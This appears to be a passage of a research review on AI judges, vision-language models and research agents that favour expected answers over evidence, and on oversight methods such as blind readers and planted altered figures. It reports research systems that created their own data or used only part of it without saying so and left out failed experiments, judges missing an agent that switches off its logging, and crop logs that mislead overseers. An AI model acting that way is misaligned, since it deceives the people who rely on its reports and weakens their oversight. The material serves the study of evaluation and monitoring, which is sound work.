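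Judges sometimes do well on such checks. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judging answers to legal questions agreed with human graders 88.3% of the time. It erred mostly by being too strict, failing 15% of the answers that people accepted and passing only about 3% of those they rejected. Separate error rates like these are more useful than overall agreement or a comparison of average scores. The judge in SciFigBench, for example, ranked models much as people did but missed nearly all the invented content that people found.

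Rare violations make calibration harder. People rejected 28% of the legal answers, which provided plenty of bad examples for calibration. If violations occur in 2% of runs, a random sample of 500 transcripts contains about ten. If the judges miss five of those, the 95% interval for their miss rate runs from 19% to 81%, and the corrected violation rate could be from about 1.3% to 5.5%. Evaluators can plant violations to get a larger sample, but only of kinds they have thought of, and the judges' miss rate may be highest on the others.

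Human labels and reference answers also contain mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of GPT-4's reference answers in a widely used benchmark and found 15 to be wrong or badly reasoned. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 agent runs that counted as successes and rejected eight. In one rejected run, the task was to find an item whose picture showed a desktop computer's screen, but the agent chose one that showed a phone's screen. A human labeller who expects success can miss such a detail as easily as a model can.

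### A judge that expects misconduct

The calculation also assumes that the judge expects good conduct. A judge whose instructions repeatedly warn about deception might expect misconduct instead, and its errors would be false alarms. GPT-4o's wrongful rejections show that a prior can make a judge too strict, and Gemini 3 Pro tended to diagnose disease when it had no medical image. No study seems to have varied a judge's expectation of misconduct while keeping the transcript the same, so the usual direction of the bias in safety evaluations is unknown.

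However, a judge that expects misconduct is likely to expect a specific kind. A judge that expects leaked data may flag harmless emails and still miss an agent that switches off its own logging. These two kinds of error can cancel out in the reported rate. If the single judge that misses 60% of the 200 violations also flags 1% of the 9,800 innocent runs, it reports 80 real violations and 98 false ones. The reported rate is then 1.8%, close to the true 2%, even though more than half of the flags are wrong.

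Reviewers who read the 178 flagged runs would quickly find the false alarms, and the reported rate would drop to 0.8%. The 120 missed violations would remain among the 9,822 unflagged runs, where a person would have to read about 82 transcripts to find one.

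## How research agents and people handle surprising results

People also tend to see what they expect, an effect psychologists measured long before VLMs existed. If automated checkers miss surprising results, people checking in their place may miss them too.

### Red spades and black hearts

In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) briefly showed 28 students five playing cards each. One to four of the five had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times at each of several longer exposures, up to one second. The students reported everything they saw or thought they saw, and a card counted as recognised once they had identified it correctly twice in a row.

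Students needed an average of 28 milliseconds to recognise normal cards and 114 milliseconds to recognise trick cards. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but still failed on about a tenth of the trick cards at one second.

All but one of the students reported at least one trick card as an ordinary card, which is the human form of prior override. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Other answers mixed the actual card with the expected one. Half of the students described red trick cards as an in-between colour such as purple or brown, but only 15% described normal red cards in the same paint that way. Some students sensed that something was wrong before they could say what it was. A report like that would give an overseer a reason to look again.

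Students recognized trick cards faster once they had seen one. Recognition took 360 milliseconds when a trick card came first in the session, 230 after one earlier trick card and 84 after two or three. Practice with normal cards did not help, so the students had probably learned to expect tricks. The exact times are doubtful, because at most half of a student's trick cards could have come after two others, and the times therefore cannot produce the overall average of 114 milliseconds. Bruner and Postman must have calculated that average differently from the separate times.

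The interpretation is also open to question. FORRT's replication database entry, *ON THE PERCEPTION OF INCONGRUITY*, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Horner and Tung in 2011, and records its outcome as mixed. They wrote that their findings did not fit the idea that people resist incongruity.

### Beliefs that shift a correlation

In *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?*, Xiong, Stokes and colleagues (2022) ran online surveys in which people learned to estimate correlations and then judged four scatterplots with the axes labelled X and Y. Participants later judged the same plots with real variable names on the axes. Some of the names suggested a relationship, such as gun ownership and violent crime, and others did not, such as the number of lawyers and annual rainfall. The true correlation was 0.4 or 0.6. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they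 believed the two variables rose together.

When the axes were labeled X and Y, the average estimates were within 0.07 of the true correlation. When the labels were real variable names, people who believed in the relationship overestimated the correlation by about 0.1, and people who did not believe in it underestimated it by about 0.1. The fitted effect is slightly smaller, with each extra point of belief adding about 0.025 to the estimate, or 0.15 from one end of the scale to the other.

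The effect appeared in 295 people who rated their beliefs at the end and in 300 who rated them at the start. Another 153 people saw the plots twice with only letters on the axes. Their second estimates differed from those people gave when the axes had real variable names, so the delay between the two rounds does not explain the shift.

Xiong and colleagues describe this only as an effect on what people report. Someone who expects a strong correlation may see the same dots as everyone else but give less weight to the outliers. Because every plot sloped upwards, the study also cannot show whether people would report a falling trend as a rising one, as models did with the altered car data.

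### A gorilla in the data

People can also miss a surprise because they never look for one. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, gave students invented data on the daily steps and body mass index of 1,786 people. Plotting one against the other revealed a picture of a gorilla waving. They asked one group to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in average daily steps, and to say what else the data showed. They asked the other group only what it could conclude.

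The odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high for students without a hypothesis as for students with one. This comparison includes only 33 students, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Students with hypotheses often did not plot the data, since they could answer their questions without a plot. Their mistake was therefore more like that of the AI reviewers that never compared a figure with the text than like misreading a plot.

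The critique *The data-hypothesis relationship* objects that finding an irrelevant gorilla is not much like making a discovery, and compares missing it to a meteorologist missing a gorilla-shaped cloud. Yanai and Lercher replied in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that they designed the test as a homage to a famous experiment in which viewers counting basketball passes overlook a person in a gorilla suit. The objection is weaker when the task is to check data, because a gorilla in a health survey shows that someone made up the numbers.

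Professional training does not prevent this kind of omission. National Geographic describes a study by Trafton Drew and colleagues in which radiologists searching lung scans for cancer nodules usually missed a gorilla in the image. Shin gave models a very similar test, using chest images with a yellow star on them.

*Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) describes an informal rerun in which a bioinformatician gave the step data to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked what they noticed. Both calculated averages and wrote code for a scatter plot, but neither mentioned anything odd about the plot's shape. When the plot was uploaded as a picture, neither recognised a gorilla. GPT-4o described an accidental "artistic pattern". Claude described curves, bands and gaps, and concluded that the data were probably artificial, which is what a data checker would need to know.

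The models may never have received their own plots as images, in which case their first answers were not failures of vision. The rerun also left out the version with hypotheses, so it did not test whether having a hypothesis makes models less likely to find the gorilla. It used single conversations with models that are now old, and no one seems to have published a rerun on newer ones.

### Agents that ignore what they have found

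A research agent plans an analysis, runs code or instruments, and interprets the output. It may fail to perceive a surprising result, as probably happened with most of the subtle faults in bluffbench2. But agents often receive results as numbers and text, and even then they can leave their conclusions unchanged when the results are surprising.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In one simulated task, the agent identifies metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and observing colours and precipitates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified the steps in a sample of the agents' written reasoning, using labels such as hypothesis, test, evidence and update.

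In 68% of these records, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It changed its belief in response to contradictory evidence in only 26%. Agents ignored evidence most often in routine workflows (82% of records), where an unused result may do little harm, but they still did so in 60% of the records from tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses.

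Some records may have contained no evidence against the agent's beliefs, so the 26% is not the rate at which agents revise their beliefs when evidence contradicts them. An agent could also use a result without writing that it did. The labels seem reliable, since they matched human labels 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25 records.

When Ríos-García and colleagues started agents with one or two steps from an earlier successful run, the agents did better on routine tasks such as building a machine-learning pipeline. On the chemical identification tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

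### Reversed data and remembered biology

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) used newer models and controlled exactly what the data showed. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. For every question, they made versions of the data files in which the evidence for the correct answer was intact, missing or reversed, and confirmed each change with a calculation chosen in advance. The agents read the files through code, so they did not have to interpret an image.

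In one question, the agent had to choose the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line the blood vessels. Zhang and Li had deleted the right answer, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noted that the gene was missing but chose it anyway, as "the only option left".

An agent gets credit in the last column of this table only if it answered the original question correctly, changed or qualified its answer when the evidence was missing, and followed the evidence when the evidence was reversed.

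| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Correct and responsive to both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Haiku, the smallest Claude model, was the least accurate and the most responsive to changed data. With so few agents, this apparent trade-off could be due to chance. Haiku's lead in responsiveness also came partly from cases where evidence was missing and it changed its answer without reporting that the evidence was missing.

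To test whether prior knowledge caused the failures, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while their accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. This is the same control as putting neutral labels on a plot, and it gave the same result. The agents could analyse the data, but familiar names made them less likely to accept what they found.

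Keeping the familiar answer can be reasonable. A biologist whose data contradicted a well-known marker gene might suspect a mislabelled file. But most of the agents that kept the familiar answer never mentioned a conflict, so a person reading the answer would not have known to check the file. Agents also followed only 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types.

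The agents gave some sign of doubt when asked separately whether the data supported their answer. They claimed full support in only 13% of the runs where they kept the old answer after a reversal, compared with 84% of the runs where they followed the new evidence.

Model judges made the problem worse. Zhang and Li gave judges the original answer key and a condensed record of each analysis, without telling them that the data had been reversed. Nearly nine times in ten, the judges scored a run that ignored the reversed data above one that followed it. Using such scores to choose or train agents would favor agents that disregard surprising results.

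Zhang and Li's eighteen questions came from one field, so they cannot give a general failure rate, and the study had no human comparison. On four synthetic genetics problems, where agents had little relevant knowledge to rely on, their answers changed with the data about as consistently as repeated runs agreed, but their accuracy was low, apparently because the analysis itself was difficult.

### Results that never reach the paper

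An agent can also analyse a surprising result correctly and then leave it out. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that automate research from idea to finished paper. They tested the systems on an invented task about sequences of coloured shapes, so the systems could not have learned its answers in training.

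Both systems chose which experiments to report using an internal score that included performance on the test data. They favoured experiments with strong test results even when training or validation results were weak. A person who ran many experiments and published only the best would make the same mistake. Because this selection favours high scores rather than expected findings, the systems would still report a surprising success but would probably leave out a surprising failure.

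*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues more broadly that an agent with a single objective is likely to discard anomalies instead of using them to question the objective. Luo and colleagues' results fit this argument, though the misconduct they found was limited. Neither system trained on the test data, and the researchers found no sign that either deliberately chose measures that made its results look better. But both systems sometimes created their own data or used only part of the data they had received, without saying so in the papers they wrote.

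Reading figures better would not catch these omissions, because a missing experiment has no figure. A language model that checked only the finished papers for such flaws was 51% accurate, about chance. Its accuracy rose to 74% when it also had the logs and code.

### A proof that matrix multiplication has an exponent of 9/4

AI systems have also produced results that contradicted strong expectations, most clearly where a computer could check them. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the method taught in school takes about n³ steps. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. Volker Strassen showed in the late 1960s that ω was at most about 2.81, and by August 2026 that bound had fallen to 2.37117. OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. On 24 November, it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 2.25.

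Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues had often expressed "extreme confidence" that ω was 2. Aaronson had doubted this, but was astonished that anyone or anything could prove a value above 2. Bill Gasarch was also surprised that there was a proof. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), he writes that he would have suspected 2.25 was the best possible value if nobody had improved on it for a while, but had never considered that this would be proved.

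The proof shows that an AI system can establish the opposite of a widely held expectation, even though that expectation must appear in much of the text that models learn from. It is not evidence that a model overcame its own prior, because these accounts do not include what the system expected, and the October result had already made 9/4 a plausible answer.

Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the result came with a partial machine-checked proof. Aaronson notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly backed their results with certificates from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The checker receives exact symbols and uses fixed rules to test whether each step follows, so nobody has to judge what a picture shows, and the plausibility of the conclusion doesn't affect the check.

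Bayes' rule shows how much the reliability of the evidence matters. Suppose experts put the odds at 99 to 1 in favour of ω = 2, and a checker accepts every valid proof and one false proof in a million. If the checker accepts a complete proof of 9/4, the odds become about 10,000 to 1 in favour of 9/4. If the evidence is instead a plot, and its reader is right 90% of the time, the evidence ratio is only 9 and the odds are still 11 to 1 against 9/4.

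Expectations can still affect how people or models read the finished theorem. Gasarch points out that the lower bound applies to arithmetic circuits, which add, subtract, multiply and divide whole quantities, and that no one has proved it for Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits. A reader who expects a statement about all computers could overlook that restriction, and checking the proof in Lean would not correct the misunderstanding.

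Most empirical research has no equivalent of a complete formal proof. A script can calculate the slope of a dose-response curve, but it cannot establish that the sensor worked or that the samples were labeled correctly. The calculations that Zhang and Li chose in advance are a partial substitute, because they determine which answer the data support before an agent interprets the data.

### Searching for surprise with the same prior

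Some researchers try to make agents record their beliefs so that a surprise is harder to ignore. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent gives each hypothesis a probability when proposing it and another after seeing the evidence, and links every change to a specific result. Without this procedure, an agent that planned its own work proposed hypotheses, tested them, and moved on to more hypotheses or tests without ever stating an updated belief. *EvoSCM* (2026) instead has agents maintain an explicit causal model and revise it when an experiment contradicts its predictions.

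A system could use such records to search for surprises. It would score each hypothesis by how far the data shift the agent's belief, then investigate those with the largest shifts. The weakness is that the agent has to read the data before its belief can change.

Take the earlier example of a field in which 95% of plots show the expected trend and a reader is right 90% of the time. If the agent sees a reversed plot, its score depends on how it reads the plot:

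| Agent's reading of the reversed plot | Belief in the expected trend before | Belief after | Size of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 95% | 68% | 27 points |
| As expected | 95% | 99% | 4 points |

When the agent misreads a contradiction as a small confirmation, the result gets about a sixth of the score it would have received if read correctly. The system would then put its effort elsewhere, and this would happen more often the more strongly the agent's prior affects its reading. In the extreme case, a search for surprise would find only the surprises the agent was already able to see.

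Misreadings of ordinary plots would also cause trouble, because they too produce large shifts and would outnumber the real surprises in this example. Calculating results directly from the data would prevent both kinds of visual error, but it would not be enough by itself. The agents in Zhang and Li's study worked from the data, and the Claude agents still kept the original answer in 30% of the reversed cases.

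### Comparing people with models

Bruner and Postman measured exposure times, Xiong and colleagues measured shifts in an estimate, and Zhang and Li counted changed answers, so we cannot use their results to tell whether people or research agents handle surprises better. Both do show a similar tendency, and the closest parallel is the effect of labels. People estimated correlations more accurately when the axes had neutral names, and agents followed reversed data more often when the genes had neutral names.

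Direct comparisons exist only for simpler tasks, and they favour people. People given two seconds to look were far better than 2025 models at counting the legs of altered animals. In the study by Lee and colleagues, people also followed falsified charts more consistently than models did. Neither task required scientific expertise, so these results may not apply to a specialist with a favourite theory.

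People may also have the advantage of not all making the same mistake. Of the 27 students who misreported trick cards as ordinary ones, 19 consistently favoured either the colour or the shape. If two students saw a red six of spades, one might report the six of hearts and the other an ordinary six of spades, and their disagreement would reveal that something was wrong with the card. Models that miscount the legs of a five-legged dog mostly agree on four. But two human researchers in the same field probably both expect a drug's effect to rise with the dose, so a second reader may add less protection with drug results than with playing cards.

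## Trials of ways to make models report what is shown

A second reader with the same expectation adds little protection, so researchers have also tried to change how a single model reads an image. They have supplied close-ups, let models zoom in, told them to look again, and trained them to depend on the relevant part of the picture. None of these methods works reliably yet.

### Close-ups of the altered part

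*Seeing What Is Actually There* tested the most obvious remedy. Its image set, PriVE-Bench, has 1,469 altered images of five kinds: objects with a missing part, objects with the wrong number of parts, changed logos, everyday objects with an unusual feature such as a different colour, and brain scans. In the scans, the pixels inside the tumour come from a different type of MRI of the same patient, and the model must judge whether the tumour area matches the rest.

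The prompt first draws attention to what is normally true and then asks about the picture, which makes the test harder than ordinary use. In the second part of the study, PriVE-Tools, the model also receives a view that directs it to the altered part. The view may be a box or outline drawn on the image, a crop, or a zoom panel that adds an enlarged detail to the full image. None of the views contains words or arrows that give away the answer. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

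| Model | Accuracy without a view | Bias rate without a view | With a crop | With a zoom panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | 51.3% | +4.5 | +4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.6% | 51.0% | +10.1 | +11.8 |
| Six open models, average | 34.5% | 61.4% | −3.6 | −3.0 |

With the zoom panel, Claude Sonnet 4 still gave the familiar answer about 40% of the time. One open model, InternVL3.5-38B, gave familiar answers less often when shown crops, but it gave unclear answers instead and its accuracy fell. Both closed models date from 2025, so newer ones may benefit more or less.

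The benefit also depended on the subject. Across all eight models, crops raised accuracy on everyday objects by 4.4 points, but neither crops nor zoom panels raised it for missing parts, counts or logos. Showing the original image with the altered one helped seven of the eight models overall but lowered average accuracy on missing parts by 17.4 points. The researchers suggest that showing the normal object may have strengthened the models' expectation of it.

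The brain scans are weak evidence of prior override. If a model gave the same answer to every scan, its accuracies on the original and altered scans would add up to about 100%. All eight models had totals below that, so there is no sign that any of them could detect the alteration without help.

Close-up crops seem to help a lot with resolution failure, where the detail is too small in the full image, but only a little with prior override. The questions in *ZoomGain* (2026) are about small details that are hard to find and make out in the full image, and adding a crop of the right spot raised four models' accuracy by 44 to 48 points. Crops can also help distinguish the two failures, because a model that still gives the familiar answer when the detail is large and clear probably had enough detail all along.

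### Models that zoom for themselves

The PriVE-Tools researchers knew which part of each image they had altered, but a working agent has to find the relevant part itself. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced ViEBench, which has 200 high-resolution images on which experts marked the area containing the evidence, on average less than 1% of the image. The table shows how four open models did on the half of the questions that also require reasoning. The shares appear to count only the questions on which the model zoomed.

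| Model | Right area, right answer | Right area, wrong answer | Wrong area, right answer | Wrong area, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56% | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| Mini-o3 | 47% | 28% | 11% | 14% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 40% | 23% | 23% | 15% |
| DeepEyes | 27% | 13% | 33% | 27% |

Mini-o3 found the right area about three-quarters of the time but gave a wrong answer in more than a third of those cases. DeepEyes gave more right answers after zooming in on the wrong area than after zooming in on the right one. The model also had the full image, so those answers may not have been guesses, but the log of its crops would mislead an overseer about what they were based on.

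The scoring is also generous. A crop counts as finding the area if it covers more than half of that area, so a crop of nearly the whole image would count even though it barely enlarges anything.

In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents report what they have zoomed in on. One of their photographs shows a woman holding up a smartphone. In one edited version she holds a calculator, and in another a TV remote. An agent solves the set only if it answers correctly for all three versions, so an agent that always answers "smartphone" scores zero.

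DeepEyes enlarged the whole remote and then wrote that the close-up confirmed it was a smartphone. When Lin and colleagues gave it only that crop in a new conversation, it answered "TV remote". This is a single example, but it is hard to explain by poor image recognition, because the model identified the remote correctly from the same crop without the rest of the scene or its own earlier text.

Reasoning helped far more on this test than in CounterCount, where it added 3.8 points. With a zoom tool and images of at most one megapixel, Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 37.5% of the 762 sets without reasoning and 59.6% at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-6-Luna rose from 18.4% to 47.4%. Even at the highest setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 still mistook the remote for a smartphone.

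### Does a model that says it is checking really look?

Models that reason at length often write sentences like "let me check the figure again". Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether writing such a sentence makes a model look at the image again. They let a model reason about an image, added such a sentence to its reasoning, and swapped the image for a similar one with a different correct answer. A model that looked again should have given the new answer.

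They ran the swap on 15 open models with 800 pairs of images, mostly mathematical diagrams and charts. Accuracy fell by 18 to 60 points compared with showing the new image from the start. For four models, they also tried a separate message in which the user asked the model to check the image again:

| Model | New image from the start | Swap after the model's own "check again" | Swap before the user's request |
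|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, standard version | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, standard version | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |

The models could clearly read the new images, and the user's request restored most of the lost accuracy. The models failed more often when Shi and colleagues kept more of the earlier reasoning. When the smaller reasoning model gave twice as much weight to the image tokens, its accuracy after an image swap rose from 36.6% to 54.8%.

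In this test, the model's expectation comes from what it has already written. Images don't normally change halfway through an answer, so the model has some reason to trust its earlier text. But a mistaken first reading would persist in the same way, so a reviewer's statement that it has rechecked a figure is weak evidence that it has. An overseer's software can easily remedy this by sending the request to check as a new message. It should do so for every figure, because a request sent only when something looks wrong would suggest an answer. Shi and colleagues could not run the swap on closed models because users can't insert words into those models' reasoning.

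### Rewarding answers that depend on the image

Ordinary training with rewards can't tell a correct reading from a correct guess. Suppose a model says that a car has four wheels. It may have counted them, or it may know that cars usually have four, and both answers earn the same reward. *Evidence-RL* (2026) describes a training method that tries to separate the two:

1. The model writes 32 answers to a question about a photograph.
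2. For each answer, the training software erases the object that the question probably concerns, replacing its image tokens with the average of neighbouring ones. It then measures how much less probable the answer has become.
3. The software repeats this with three other areas of about the same size.
4. It combines the results into a margin, m, between −1 and 1. The margin is positive if erasing the object made the answer less probable than erasing the other areas did.
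5. It calculates a reward for each answer and adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely.

The reward is:

reward = correctness × g(m) + 0.1 × m, where g(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh(m / 0.2))

The function g rises from about 0 to about 1 as the margin grows. A fully correct answer (correctness of 1) earns 0.98 with a margin of 0.3 but only 0.17 with a margin of −0.15. A completely wrong answer can't earn more than 0.1, so a model gains little by depending on the right object if its answer is still wrong. The software takes object positions from existing labels, so nobody has to mark the evidence for each question.

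The method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on nine benchmarks from 61.2% to 67.1%. The model's score rose from 12.2% to 26.4% on FREAK, which includes pictures that contradict expectation, such as a rolling pin with one handle. Average gains for the four base models ranged from 1.3 to 11.3 points.

A controlled comparison on Qwen3.5-9B shows how much of this came from the new reward:

| Training | FREAK | MMMU | Average of nine benchmarks |
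|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 66.2% | 62.5% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 18.7% | 36.0% | 61.2% |
| Evidence-RL | 23.1% | 75.7% | 73.8% |

The 12.6-point lead over correctness-only training is partly because the control model got worse, losing 30 points on MMMU, a test of expert-level questions from many subjects. On FREAK, rewarding correct answers alone produced two-thirds of the gain.

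Lin and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on altered photographs. Their method gives a correct answer extra weight if the model also answers correctly on the other versions of the same picture. At full resolution, it raised the share of picture sets that Qwen3.5-9B solved from 34.6% to 63.3%. The model reached 58.7% with the same training without the extra weight, and 58.1% when trained on only one version from each set. Suitable training questions seem to account for most of the improvement.

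They also trained the model on written passages that contradict well-known facts. This training may be useful for judges that read text. The share of passages for which the model answered correctly on all three versions rose from 58.6% to 81.9%, although here too the extra weight added only about one percentage point.

Weakening a prior can stop a model from using general knowledge when it should. When a question about the mass of a cement truck came with a blank image, the original model chose "20 tons", the correct option, while the model trained with Evidence-RL replied that it could not tell from the image. That reply would be good for a question about a figure, but general knowledge was enough to answer this one. The harm seems limited, since average accuracy on eight text-only tests fell by only 0.27 points.

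Neither study tested plots whose trends contradict their labels. Steering is also not a general fix, and it requires access to the model's internals. An overseer using a closed model can work only with its inputs and outputs.

### Calculating instead of looking

The most direct way to avoid misreading a plot is to calculate the answer from the data. Good evidence supports parts of this procedure. In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, for example, being able to run code helped a reviewer find more numerical errors. But the agents that Zhang and Li tested often kept the familiar answer even though they worked from the data, so someone should choose the calculation in advance and a script should report the result.

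Raw data may be unavailable, especially for published papers. Asking a model to list the plotted values first does not solve this, because the model still has to read them from the plot. Calculations also reveal only what someone thought to check. In the cholesterol data from bluffbench2, a correctly calculated slope would not reveal that someone had filled in missing values from a fitted line.

### Describing the figure before seeing the claim

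A reviewer could first receive a figure with its title, axis names, legend and caption covered but the axis numbers visible. The reviewer would describe the pattern, and the software would save that description before revealing the labels and then the paper's claim.

Experimenters have tested parts of this sequence. Models described plots with neutral labels well. In the bluffbench prompt trials, having the model write a memo before answering helped with invented data but not with well-known data sets. The model already knew the names when it wrote the memo. The full sequence is still a proposal for how to review papers.

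When the labels are hidden, a reader doesn't know which line is the control group or whether a lower score is better, and can't notice that a body temperature of 60°C is impossible. The labels therefore have to be restored before anyone judges the result. The description written without labels should stay in the record unchanged, so that any later contradiction of it is visible.

### Using a separate blind reader

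Another option is to give the figure to a second model that has not seen the paper or the earlier conversation. The blind clock readers showed that this can work on a large scale for a narrow question, and the DeepEyes example suggests that a fresh conversation can remove an error. Blind reading of figures in AI peer review is a proposal based on such results.

The main model in the bluffbench trials usually doubted or ignored descriptions like the blind reader's, so a script should compare the blind reading ("rising", "flat" or "falling") with the paper's claim and send any mismatch to a person. Even with the labels hidden, the picture itself may create expectations.

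Blind readers raise false alarms, because they report what they see however unlikely it is. Take the earlier example of 1,000 plots, 50 of them reversed, and a reader who is right 90% of the time:

| Rule for flagging a plot | Reversed plots caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One blind reader reports a reversal | 45 | 95 |
| Two blind readers both report a reversal | about 40 | about 10 |

If the two readers' errors are independent, adding the second reader removes most of the false alarms but causes about five more missed reversals and doubles the number of readings. After the readings are recorded, expectations are still useful for deciding which flags to investigate first.

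### Planting altered figures among real ones

An overseer can estimate a reviewer's miss rate by secretly adding figures with known errors to its work. Suppose the overseer plants 60 altered figures and the reviewer flags all of them. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^60. That chance falls to 5% when p is 4.9%, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 5%. The bound rises quickly with each miss:

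| Planted figures missed, out of 60 | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 12.4% |

Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 planted figures with no misses.

The bound applies only to errors like the planted ones. If all 60 figures have reversed trends, a perfect score is almost no evidence that the reviewer would notice a few suspicious points among hundreds. The overseer also needs to vary the subjects, because a reversed trend in an obscure data set is a weaker test of prior override than one that contradicts a textbook.

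A reviewer that flagged every figure would also get a perfect score, so the batch should include the unaltered version of each planted figure. The test is much stricter if the reviewer gets credit only when it judges both versions correctly. DeepEyes, for instance, answered correctly on 36% of Lin and colleagues' one-megapixel images but got every image right in only 3% of the sets.

Researchers have planted errors in the text of papers to compare AI reviewers. One proposal extends this to planting altered figures to monitor a reviewer in daily use. This would take skilled work, because people would have to make convincing alterations and replace them before models learn to recognise them. They would also have to keep a reliable list of what they planted, or a false figure could end up in the scientific record.
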